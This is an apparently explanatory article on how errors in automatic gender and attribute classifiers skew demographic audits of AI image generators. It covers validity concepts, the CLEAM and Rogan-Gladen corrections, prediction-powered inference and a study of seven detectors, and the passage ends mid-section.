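# The validity of automatic classifiers in demographic audits of AI-generated images

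## What an audit of generated people measures

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a surgeon" does not specify the surgeon's gender, age or skin tone, so the generator fills these in. Researchers and developers study the results with demographic audits, in which they generate many images of people and report how often each group appears. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies of bias in image generators. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those 32 looked at occupations.

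Because labeling thousands of pictures by hand is rarely practical, most auditors use an attribute classifier, software that assigns a label such as "woman" or "aged 30" to a pictured person. The percentages they publish therefore depend on both the generator and the classifier, and the classifier's mistakes affect the findings about the generator. How much they distort those findings depends on how often the classifier errs, which people it mislabels, and what counts as an error when the pictured person does not exist.

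### From prompt to percentage

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, followed the usual sequence. They picked 20 occupations, ten historically held mostly by men and ten mostly by women, and put each into five gender-neutral templates such as "a headshot of a [occupation]". Four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, each produced 20 images per prompt, 8,000 in all. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis package, labelled 76.4% of the images "Man" and the rest "Woman". From the oldest version to the newest, the share labelled "Man" was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Gupta and Brown compared the results with an even split and with the share of women that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for each occupation. They concluded that the generators make most occupations look more male than they are, and that newer versions are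 not reliably better.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result. For a given occupation and generator, the male share varied across the five prompt templates with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, although with only 20 images per template, chance alone would produce a good part of that spread. Sample size also limits precision. With 100 images per occupation and generator, the margin of error near an even split is about 9.8 points either way, and 16 of the 80 combinations were within that distance of an even split.

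The benchmark is harder to settle. US statistics have no single category for "cleaner". Women make up about 29% of janitors and about 89% of housekeeping cleaners, and Gupta and Brown used a blend of 46%. Women made up 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners, so the shortfall is about 9 to 21 points if the prompt means janitors and about 69 to 81 points if it means housekeeping cleaners. Other audits don't use labour statistics. *DALL-Eval* (2022), an early audit with 83 professions, measured the distance from a uniform distribution. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) defines one common kind of bias as a neutral prompt's failure to produce women and men with equal probability. The two benchmarks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pictures. The oldest Stable Diffusion version drew 65% of nurses as women, which is too many compared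 with parity and too few compared with the workforce, where the figure is 87%.

Auditors also discard images before they count, a step that gets less attention. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, generated 3,217,000 images of everyday scenes and kept 2,293,295. They removed pictures without a person, 302,829 pictures in which nobody's gender was clear, and pictures with at least one man and one woman. The last rule simplifies counting, but the resulting shares leave out every mixed scene. *BiasIG* (2026) describes a pipeline that retries when the labelling model returns "unknown" and discards the image if it keeps failing. If the model returns "unknown" more often for women than for men, this rule removes a larger share of women than of men from the sample. Keeping every image also has a drawback. Gupta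 and Brown ran DeepFace with its face-detection requirement switched off, which makes it return a gender even for a picture in which it finds no face. They report a detected face in every image, but a complete set of labels could not by itself confirm that.

### The labelling software

Auditors choose among four kinds of classifier. Face-attribute networks, such as DeepFace and FairFace, learn from labelled photographs. A detector crops the face, the network computes a score for each category on a fixed list, and the highest-scoring category becomes the label. Some networks also use the body, such as MiVOLO, which can estimate age and gender when the face is hidden. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) used MiVOLO on 40,636 images from the sharing platform CivitAI.

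CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, needs no demographic training. It converts a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers that are close together when the two match. The auditor compares the image with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and chooses the closer match. Wu and colleagues note that this comparison often uses the entire image, so a hard hat or a kitchen can influence the result.

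Vision-language models take both images and text, so an auditor can ask them a question about a picture. Girrbach and colleagues cut each detected person out of the picture so that the background wouldn't suggest a gender, then asked the model InternVL2-8B to choose between "female", "male" and "unclear". They shuffled the order of the options because such models can be biased towards a particular answer letter.

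Pixel-colour pipelines measure skin colour without using categories of people. They locate the skin in the picture, average its colour, and convert the result to a number or to the nearest shade on a skin-tone scale.

### What counts as the right label

Testing any of these classifiers requires a reference label, which the tester treats as correct. The tester can ask a real person in a photograph for that label, but a generated face belongs to no real person and has no gender identity, date of birth or ancestry. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, write that such figures have "no inherent gender or ethnicity", though they have features that viewers read as social markers. Girrbach and colleagues add that guessing is more acceptable here than with photographs, because the guess cannot misidentify a real person. The tester must still get the reference label from viewers,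 the prompt or the pixels.

Viewers' judgments are the best reference for most audits, because the concern is what people see in generated pictures. The relevant quantity is therefore the apparent attribute, meaning what a viewer takes the pictured person to be. But viewers differ in their judgments. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes an experiment with faces that the researchers had designed to look male, female or neutral. Participants rated the same face so differently that the researchers based their analysis on each participant's own rating instead of the intended label. A reference based on viewers' judgments therefore needs several people and some account of how often they agree.

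Using the prompt as the correct label is a much cheaper way to test a classifier. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted two generators for groups such as "three Black women" and treated every face as correctly described. On 1,832 faces, FairFace matched the prompt's gender 99.7% of the time, CLIP 99.9% and DeepFace 92.7%. For race, the figures were 95.7%, 95.3% and 87.7%. So these generators seem to produce the gender and race specified when a prompt states them explicitly. But the faces in an ordinary audit come from prompts that mention neither, and they may well be more ambiguous than faces generated from a prompt that says "Black woman". The test also used only four racial categories and left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces, which classifiers often confuse with others.

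Image generators can get age wrong, however, even when the prompt specifies it. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, examined 430 pictures of museum curators and of women in cultural jobs. ChatGPT-4o wrote the detailed prompts, and DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, drew the pictures. Of the 710 attributes that the prompts specified, 15.6% were wrong in the pictures. Glasses were wrong in about 4% of cases, but age was wrong in 8 of 16 pictures of women and in 20 of 58 pictures of curators. Among attributes with a reasonably large sample, only the curators' clothing had a comparable error rate, at 38.3%. All eight women whose age was wrong looked too young. A tester who treated these prompts as ground truth would blame the classifier for the generator's errors and conclude that an accurate age estimator guesses too young.

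These rates include ChatGPT-4o's mistakes as well as DALL-E 3's, because ChatGPT-4o also estimated the ages. The prompts are also vague. All 58 curator prompts with an age asked for someone "middle-aged", and ChatGPT-4o put 19 of the faces below 30, 30 between 30 and 40, and 9 between 40 and 50. The published count of 20 errors roughly fits treating people in their thirties as middle-aged, while starting middle age at 40 would give 49. Gender errors were less common in an earlier study by Spennemann, where 6.3% of 79 images deviated from the gender in the prompt. OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, and newer generators may follow prompts more closely, but an auditor would have to check that before using the prompt as a reference.

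Measuring pixel colour gives a repeatable number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but that number combines the effects of skin and light. A researcher can hold a colour meter against a real person's arm, but a generated face has no skin to measure, so only a viewer's interpretation separates a dark complexion from a deep shadow. Colour also doesn't establish race or ethnicity. Pixel values can support a claim about the colours in a set of images, but little else.

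Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid labeling individual people. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, grouped them into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and counted how often pictures of professions fell into each cluster. But they interpreted the clusters using the words in the prompts, so the method still relies on the generator to depict the named genders and ethnicities accurately.

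### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to computer science the vocabulary social scientists use for measuring things they cannot observe directly. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status, that must be inferred from other observations. Apparent gender can be treated as a construct too. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs. It has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct, which is always a matter of degree and open to argument. A classifier that returns the same label every time it processes the same file is reliable, but the label may still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too heavy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

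Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into several aspects, some of which bear directly on audits. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole construct. A classifier with only two gender categories does not, and adding a third may change little. When Girrbach and colleagues offered "nonbinary" as an answer, InternVL2-8B chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people. Discriminant validity fails when the measure picks up something else, as when a classifier assigns gender based on a hard hat.

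Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Luccioni and colleagues ran a captioning model and a question-answering model on their pictures of professions. A gendered word appeared in 97.66% of the captions but only 45.56% of the answers. Even so, the two models' estimates of the share of women differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points for each of three generators. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can create a false sense of security. Two models trained on similar web pictures may also make the same mistakes.

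Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a measurement instrument, such as a classifier, may be valid in one context but not in another. Girrbach and colleagues applied InternVL2-8B to millions of generated figures, relying on a test in which it correctly labelled 228 of 229 pictures from VisoGender, a set of photographs with human labels. Gupta and Brown did check DeepFace on their own generated images, but one author looked at only 50 of them and agreed with 48 labels. With a sample that small, the real rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 87% and 99%.

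### Counting the mistakes

In an invented example, a tester runs a classifier on 100 generated images, of which 20 have the reference label "woman" and 80 have the reference label "man". A confusion table shows how many images received each combination of reference label and classifier label.

| Reference label | Classifier: woman | Classifier: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 14 | 6 | 20 |
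| Man | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The classifier labels 92 of 100 images correctly, but its per-class accuracy, the probability that a member of a given class gets the correct label, is 70% for women (14 of 20) and 97.5% for men (78 of 80). As a result, the measured share of women is 16%, while the true share, meaning the fraction of images with the reference label "woman", is 20%. An auditor can correct the measured share by using both per-class accuracies, but overall accuracy is not enough. In Gupta and Brown's sample of 50 images, only about 12 would have shown women if the sample resembled the whole set, and two mistakes among 12 women would be far more serious than two among 38 men.

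Raw agreement has another weakness: two labellers who both choose "man" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement one would expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the table, *p*ₒ is 0.92. The reference labels are 20% "woman" and the classifier's are 16%, so by chance both would be "woman" in 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032 of cases and "man" in 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. That makes *p*ₑ 0.704 and kappa 0.216 / 0.296, or about 0.73. A classifier that labelled everyone a man would agree with the reference 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

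Kappas from different tasks are hard to compare. *ContextBias* (2026) reports a raw agreement of 0.826 and a kappa of 0.822 between its automated pipeline and human annotators. The two figures are nearly equal because the labelling scheme allowed many answers, so chance agreement was only about 2%. With two equally common labels, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.65.

Kappa also does not measure whether the mistakes fall evenly across groups. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. Someone who measures people carelessly with a ruler will sometimes be a little too high and sometimes a little too low, and these random errors average out over many measurements. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so even a million profiles would overstate the difference between them. This is differential error, meaning error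 whose size or direction depends on the group. The classifier in the table has it, since it misses 30% of the women and 2.5% of the men. Equal error rates distort the result less, but with two labels the errors do not cancel completely. A 5% error rate for both groups would label four men as women and one woman as a man, raising the measured share of women from 20% to 23%.

A classifier's error rate can also differ between generators, which matters when an audit ranks them. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain a male share of 76.4% against a benchmark of 50%, and they are probably right about that figure. But the male share rises only from 77.0% in the oldest version of Stable Diffusion to 81.0% in the third, SDXL. DeepFace could produce that whole increase by missing an additional one in six of the women in SDXL's pictures, and a check of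 50 images spread over four generators cannot rule that out. *EquiSteer* (2026) reports a more informative check, in which two annotators labelled 600 images without seeing CLIP's output. It then examines whether CLIP's disagreements with the annotators shifted the reported gap between groups in one direction.

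## How classifier errors change the measured share of women and men

An accurate classifier can still mismeasure the share of women and men, though researchers who tried to make image generators fairer had generally assumed otherwise. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) compared software labels with human labels for the same generated images. One network labelled about 97% of faces correctly but put the share of women three percentage points too low. The paper also offers a correction, which works if the auditor knows how often the classifier mislabels women and how often it mislabels men.

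### The hand-labelled images

Teo and colleagues used three generators. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, both trained on a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA-HQ, take no prompt and produce only faces. Each supplied about 9,000 faces. Stable Diffusion supplied about 2,000 images from four gender-neutral prompts, which read "A photo with the face of" followed by "an individual", "a human being", "one person" or "a person".

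Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image independently, and the researchers used the majority label. All four workers agreed on 97% of the faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin and on 99% of the Stable Diffusion images. The researchers discarded the images that workers found unidentifiable (3% and 1%, respectively), which makes the test slightly easier than a real audit.

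Four networks, trained on CelebA-HQ to recognise gender and black hair, classified the images from the two face generators. CLIP classified the images from Stable Diffusion. Each measurement averaged the classifier's results over 30 random batches of 400 labelled images.

### From the true share to the measured share

Let *p* be the true share of class 0, which here means women. Let *a*₀ be the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly and *a*₁ the probability that it labels a man correctly. The label "woman" then goes to two sets of images: the women whom the classifier gets right, who make up *p* × *a*₀ of the total, and the men whom it gets wrong, who make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₁). Therefore

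measured share = *p* × *a*₀ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₁).

ResNet-18, the most accurate of the four networks on gender, labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men correctly in a test on real photographs. StyleGAN2's faces were 64.2% women according to the human labels. The formula predicts a measured share of 0.642 × 0.947 + 0.358 × 0.017 = 0.614, and the network measured 0.610. By the formula, women mislabelled as men make up 3.4% of all images and men mislabelled as women only 0.6%, so the measured share of women is too low.

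The same classifier can overstate the share of women for one generator and understate it for another. Its two kinds of mistake, labelling women as men and men as women, cancel when *p*(1 − *a*₀) equals (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₁). For ResNet-18, this happens when the true share of women is about 24%. The classifier understates the share of women when it is higher than that and overstates it when it is lower. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade the answers of other models.

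Classifier errors therefore move every measured share towards the classifier's balance point, sometimes by a lot. Teo and colleagues also mixed real photographs in known proportions and measured them with a network that judged whether a person was young. The network was correct for 74.9% of the first class and 85.2% of the second. When the true share of the first class was 90%, the measured share was 69.0%, and when the true share was 50%, the measured share was 45.0%. A very lopsided generator can thus look much more balanced than it is. The same errors affect any summary computed from the measured shares, including entropy, a score of how evenly the images are spread across groups.

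### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction, which Teo and colleagues call CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement:

corrected share = (measured share − (1 − *a*₁)) / (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1).

The denominator is a woman's chance of being labeled "woman" minus a man's chance of being labeled "woman". For ResNet-18 that is 0.947 − 0.017 = 0.930, so the corrected share for StyleGAN2 is (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 0.638. This is 0.4 percentage points below the human figure.

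Teo and colleagues give the uncorrected error as 4.98%. That number is relative, the result of dividing the gap of 0.032 by the true share of 0.642. In percentage points the error is 3.2. The other three networks did worse on the same faces:

| Network | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Measured share of women | Corrected share, as published | Corrected share, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
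| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 62.6% |

An auditor who relied on VGG-16 would have reported that StyleGAN2 generated nearly equal numbers of women and men, although almost two thirds of its faces were women. Two of the published corrections don't match the values calculated from the published accuracies, and the larger discrepancy is one point, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. Even so, the corrected shares are within 1.6 points of the human figure, while the measured shares differ from it by 3.2 to 11 points.

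CLEAM also gives an interval, by putting both ends of the uncorrected interval through the formula. For ResNet-18, the uncorrected interval of 60.2% to 61.8% missed the true share, while the corrected interval of 62.9% to 64.6% includes it. But the method treats the classifier's accuracies as exactly known, and the intervals seem too narrow as a result. Across the four networks, two attributes and two face generators, 5 of the 16 published intervals miss the human-labelled share, whereas 95% intervals should miss about one time in twenty. Five misses is a lot, even allowing for the fact that the 16 results reuse the same images and so are not independent.

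On Stable Diffusion images, CLIP erred in the other direction, overstating the share of women by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the prompt. In photographs, it labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly. Changing the prompt from "one person" to "a person" had a far larger effect, raising the share of women from 22.6% to 54.8% by the human labels. An uncorrected classifier could easily have detected a difference of that size.

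The correction changes only the total, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which images the classifier got wrong. Dong and Wang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They argue that predicting gender always limits people's ability to define their own, but that predicted labels can still support valid conclusions about aggregate gaps between women and men. Audits of image generators are one of their three case studies. They add that such labels cannot capture discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and a formula with two classes has the same limit. For attributes with three or more labels, the auditor needs the probability of every possible mislabelling and solves one equation per label. Teo and colleagues set out those equations but tested only attributes with two classes.

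### Comparing two generators

Many studies use the measured share to show that a new method makes a generator fairer. Teo and colleagues point out that some of the published gains were smaller than the measurement error they had found. They put the relative gain from importance weighting, a well-known method, at 2.35%. Two later methods, one of them their own, improved on it by 0.75% and 0.32%, the latter being about 0.14 percentage points.

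These numbers do cast doubt on the gains, but a large error in each share does not by itself make the difference between two shares wrong. If the classifier has the same accuracies on both generators, subtracting one measured share from the other gives

measured difference = (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1) × true difference.

Subtracting one measured share from another cancels the constant part of the error, and the rest shrinks the difference. With ResNet-18, a true improvement of 10 points would appear as 9.3. Apart from sampling noise, such a classifier cannot show an improvement where there is none or show a real one as a decline. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) reports similar shrinkage in online advertising, where ignoring errors in inferred demographics can lead auditors to underestimate how unevenly a platform shows its ads.

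Teo and colleagues rechecked importance weighting by training one generator with it and one without. The method reduced the majority gender's share from 72.7% to 68.0% before they corrected for classifier errors, and from 73.8% to 69.0% afterwards. The correction barely changed the size of the reduction, but this was almost inevitable because they applied the same classifier accuracies to both generators.

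Unequal accuracies are the real danger. Suppose that two generators each produce 10% women, and that the classifier labels 98% of the women correctly for both. It labels 98% of the first generator's men correctly but only 92% of the second's, perhaps because the second draws more men with long hair. The measured shares of women are then

- 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.6% for the first generator
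- 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 17.0% for the second.

The second generator seems to produce nearly 50% more women than the first, although the two are equally skewed. The effect is large because men make up 90% of the images, so a small increase in the share of men misclassified as women adds many images to the count of women. In a rarer group, the misclassified images can outnumber the correctly classified ones. Generating more images doesn't remove this error. With 2,000 images from each generator, the gap is almost five standard errors wide, so a significance test would wrongly indicate that the generators differ.

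Gupta and Brown report a statistically significant rise in the male share from the oldest version of Stable Diffusion to SDXL (p = 0.002). Their test allows for chance in which images the generator produced, but not for a change in DeepFace's accuracy between versions.

A comparison of two generators can still be wrong after the shares are corrected if the auditor uses one set of accuracies for both. In the invented example, applying the first generator's accuracies to both gives 10.0% and 15.6%, a slightly wider false gap than before correction. Using the second generator's own accuracy of 92% for men gives 10.0% for both.

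Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this among language models. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a third model judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used shared accuracies put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma 3's answers, where *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1 was only 0.09. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake. A gender classifier with a value of 0.93 would magnify mistakes very little, but would not remove them.

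An auditor can also compare the size of a classifier's errors with the size of the measured effect. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) studied how the emotion named in a prompt changes the faces that eight generators produce. Its attractiveness classifier erred on 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces. The study found a 13.9-point gap in attractiveness between angry and neutral faces, and it argues that these unequal error rates cannot explain the gap unless the classifier also treats angry faces differently from neutral ones. The calculation supports this as far as gender is concerned, because even a switch from all-male to all-female faces would change the average error rate by only 14 points, and the real change in gender mix was presumably much smaller.

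### Do accuracies from photographs carry over?

The correction requires the classifier's accuracies on the generated images, but Teo and colleagues measured them on photographs, as most auditors would. They then used human labels of generated images to check whether the accuracies were similar. ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.7% of women in photographs, 94.0% in StyleGAN2's images and 95.7% in StyleSwin's. It correctly labelled 98.3%, 98.4% and 96.6% of men, respectively. The other networks' accuracies were also within about two percentage points of their accuracies on photographs, for both gender and black hair. On Stable Diffusion's images, CLIP correctly labelled 99% to 100% of women and 97% to 98% of men, close to its results on CelebA-HQ.

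This result is encouraging, but the test was close to the easiest possible. The two face generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs as the classifiers, so their faces resembled the ones in the accuracy test. The Stable Diffusion prompts all specified a face. An audit of occupations also includes images of surgeons in masks and construction workers in helmets, and the study gives no evidence that a classifier would be equally accurate on those. Teo and colleagues warn that a large mismatch between the test photographs and the generated images would spoil the correction.

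Even a modest mismatch between a classifier's accuracy on photographs and on generated faces can leave an error as large as the one the correction was supposed to remove. If ResNet-18 had labelled only 90% of StyleGAN2's women correctly, the measured share of women would have been about 58.4%. An auditor who still used the 94.7% from photographs would correct this to 61.0%, leaving an error of 3.2 points. Testing the classifier on faces from the audited generators, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön did, avoids this mismatch if the reference labels can be trusted.

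### A correction from 1978

Epidemiologists have used the formula behind CLEAM's corrected share for decades. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In epidemiology, *a*₀ is the test's sensitivity, the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and *a*₁ is its specificity, the probability that a person without the disease tests negative.

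The Rogan-Gladen estimator removes bias at the price of a wider interval, for two reasons. Dividing by *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1 stretches the sampling error along with the share. The interval grows by about 8% for ResNet-18 and 39% for VGG-16, and it would double for a classifier with a value of 0.5. The accuracies are also estimates from a limited number of test images, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the full variance. If *m* is the measured share among *n* audited images, and the accuracy test contained *n*₀ women and *n*₁ men, it is

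[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *p*² × *a*₀(1 − *a*₀)/*n*₀ + (1 − *p*)² × *a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n*₁] / (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1)².

CLEAM's interval leaves out the second and third terms. For StyleGAN2 and ResNet-18, it extends about 0.9 points either way. If the accuracies came from a test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the full formula would widen this to 1.3 points either way. With 100 of each, the figure would be 3.3 points, about as large as the bias.

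Edwards and colleagues use a survey of HIV among pregnant people in East Africa to show how correcting for test errors can add uncertainty. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small group of uninfected people, in which a single false positive determines the estimated error rate.

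The formula can produce impossible results. If a classifier mislabels 3% of men as women and measures 2% women among a generator's construction workers, the corrected share of women is negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that this happens often and that the estimator treats the test's accuracy as certain. The second objection applies more to how many people use the formula than to the 1978 paper. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen did allow for estimated accuracies, although their interval performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues find an impossible result useful because it shows that the accuracies and the measured share are incompatible. The accuracy test may have used people or pictures too unlike those in the main study.

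Lee and colleagues adapted the estimator for language models that act as judges, with an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty and an adjustment for small samples. They also recommend hand-labelling a small pilot sample to find which class contributes more to the uncertainty, then giving that class most of the remaining labels. In an audit where 90% of the images show men, errors on men usually matter more, so a test set with equal numbers of women and men would waste effort.

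### Labelling part of the audit by hand

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that makes no assumptions about the classifier. The auditor labels a random subsample of the audited images by hand, then calculates the classifier's share of women in that subsample minus the hand-labelled share. Subtracting this difference from the classifier's share in the remaining images gives the estimate.

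The invented table in the previous section can serve as the subsample. People labelled 20 of its 100 images as women, and the classifier labelled 16. Suppose that the classifier labels 17% of a further 10,000 images from the same generator as women. Prediction-powered inference adds the missing four points and arrives at 21%. The approximate margins of error at 95% confidence are as follows:

| Method | Estimated share of women | Margin of error |
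|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 17.0% | ±0.7 points, ignoring its mistakes |
| The 100 hand labels alone | 20.0% | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 21.5% | ±7.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 21.0% | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 20.8% | ±5.3 points |

Rogan-Gladen does little better here than ignoring the classifier, because its estimate of the accuracy for women is based on only 20 women. Prediction-powered inference needs only the average gap between the classifier's labels and the hand labels over all 100 images. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, as long as the hand-labelled images are a random sample of the audited set. When the classifier is poor, the original version of prediction-powered inference can do worse than the hand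 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the classifier less weight the less its labels agree with the hand labels. For labels with two classes, Chen and colleagues show that this tuned version is asymptotically as precise as any method can be under their general assumptions.

The ranking of the correction methods can change if the hand-labelled images come from outside the audit. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when the test set has a different mix of classes, provided that the accuracies stay the same, but prediction-powered inference may become biased. Teo and colleagues tested their networks on photographs of half women and half men, of which ResNet-18 would classify 48.2% as women, a gap of 1.8 points. Prediction-powered inference would add that gap to the 61.0% measured for StyleGAN2, giving 62.8%, compared with 63.8% from Rogan-Gladen and 64.2%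 from the human labels. Rogan-Gladen is therefore the better choice for an auditor who has only accuracies from photographs, while PPI++ is preferable for one who can label a random part of the audit.

Comparing generators requires hand-labelled images from each one. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. If DeepFace disagrees with people on 4% of images, as it did in Gupta and Brown's small check, a four-point difference between two versions of Stable Diffusion would need roughly 350 hand labels per version to exceed the margin of error.

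## Seven gender detectors tested on 6,000 generated images

The corrections described so far assume that every image in an audit shows one person whom viewers would call a woman or a man. But image generators also produce groups, empty scenes and people seen from behind, and a classifier may assign a gender to those too. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both this problem and ordinary mislabelling by running seven automatic gender detectors, most of them common in earlier audits, on 6,000 generated images that people had also labelled.

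### The images and the human labels

The prompts followed the pattern "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". The researchers filled the pattern with 100 words or phrases: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places. They included "one real" to discourage groups and cartoons. Three openly available generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each produced 20 images per prompt.

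Three of the researchers worked out labelling rules on 150 images. Two annotators then labelled the whole set independently (Cohen's kappa 0.86) and discussed their disagreements. On average, 63.57% of the images showed a man and 24.18% a woman. In another 12.48%, the annotators could not judge or agree on the gender. Lyu and colleagues call these "low-quality images", but "unclear images" is a better name, because the group includes pictures of several people or of somebody's back, which may be well drawn. Unclear images made up 7% of the output of Stable Diffusion 3 and about 18% of SDXL's.

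Other audits may contain far fewer such images. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) describes an audit of how six generators, most of them newer, depict hospital professions. The researchers labelled 15,000 images by hand and had to replace only 68 because the picture showed both a man and a woman or nobody at all. When a surgical mask hid the face, they settled the gender by majority vote instead of setting the image aside. The prompts probably matter too, since a request for a paramedic describes a person more concretely than a request for someone "loyal", which gave Lyu and colleagues at least one picture without a person.

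### The bias score

Lyu and colleagues summarised each generator with a model bias score. If a prompt produces *n*ₘ images of men and *n*𝒻 images of women, its skew is

|*n*ₘ − *n*𝒻| / (*n*ₘ + *n*𝒻),

and the model bias score is the average skew over all 100 prompts. A prompt with 16 men and 4 women has a skew of 0.6. The score is 1 if each prompt produces only men or only women, and 0 if each produces equal numbers.

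In practice, even a fair generator would score above 0. If every image were equally likely to show a woman or a man, the average skew would be about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and 0.38 with four, because small samples rarely split exactly in half. A detector that discards many images therefore raises the score even if it discards them at random.

Three of the seven detectors, CLIP, MiVOLO and FairFace, appeared above. CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are variants of CLIP that are meant to discard doubtful images. The researchers asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, whether the person looked like a male or a female. Face++, a commercial service from the Chinese company Megvii, returned no predictions for the images from Stable Diffusion 3.

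| Source of the labels | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no result | 0.594 |
| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |

An auditor using any of the seven detectors would have correctly concluded that these generators are heavily skewed. MiVOLO's scores are within 3% of the human scores, and FairFace's are within 6%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no detector captures the actual bias accurately, which seems a harsh assessment of MiVOLO and FairFace when only the totals are considered.

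The detectors are less reliable for ranking generators. By the human labels, SDXL is the most skewed generator and Dreamlike is clearly the least. CLIP-Prob overstates Dreamlike's score by 26.95% and so ranks it as more skewed than Stable Diffusion 3. Plain CLIP wrongly ranks Stable Diffusion 3 as more skewed than SDXL, although the human scores for those two are close.

### Which images the detectors counted

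A detector decides whether to count each image and which gender to assign it. Lyu and colleagues scored these two decisions separately. The last two columns of the table below cover only clear images that the detector kept.

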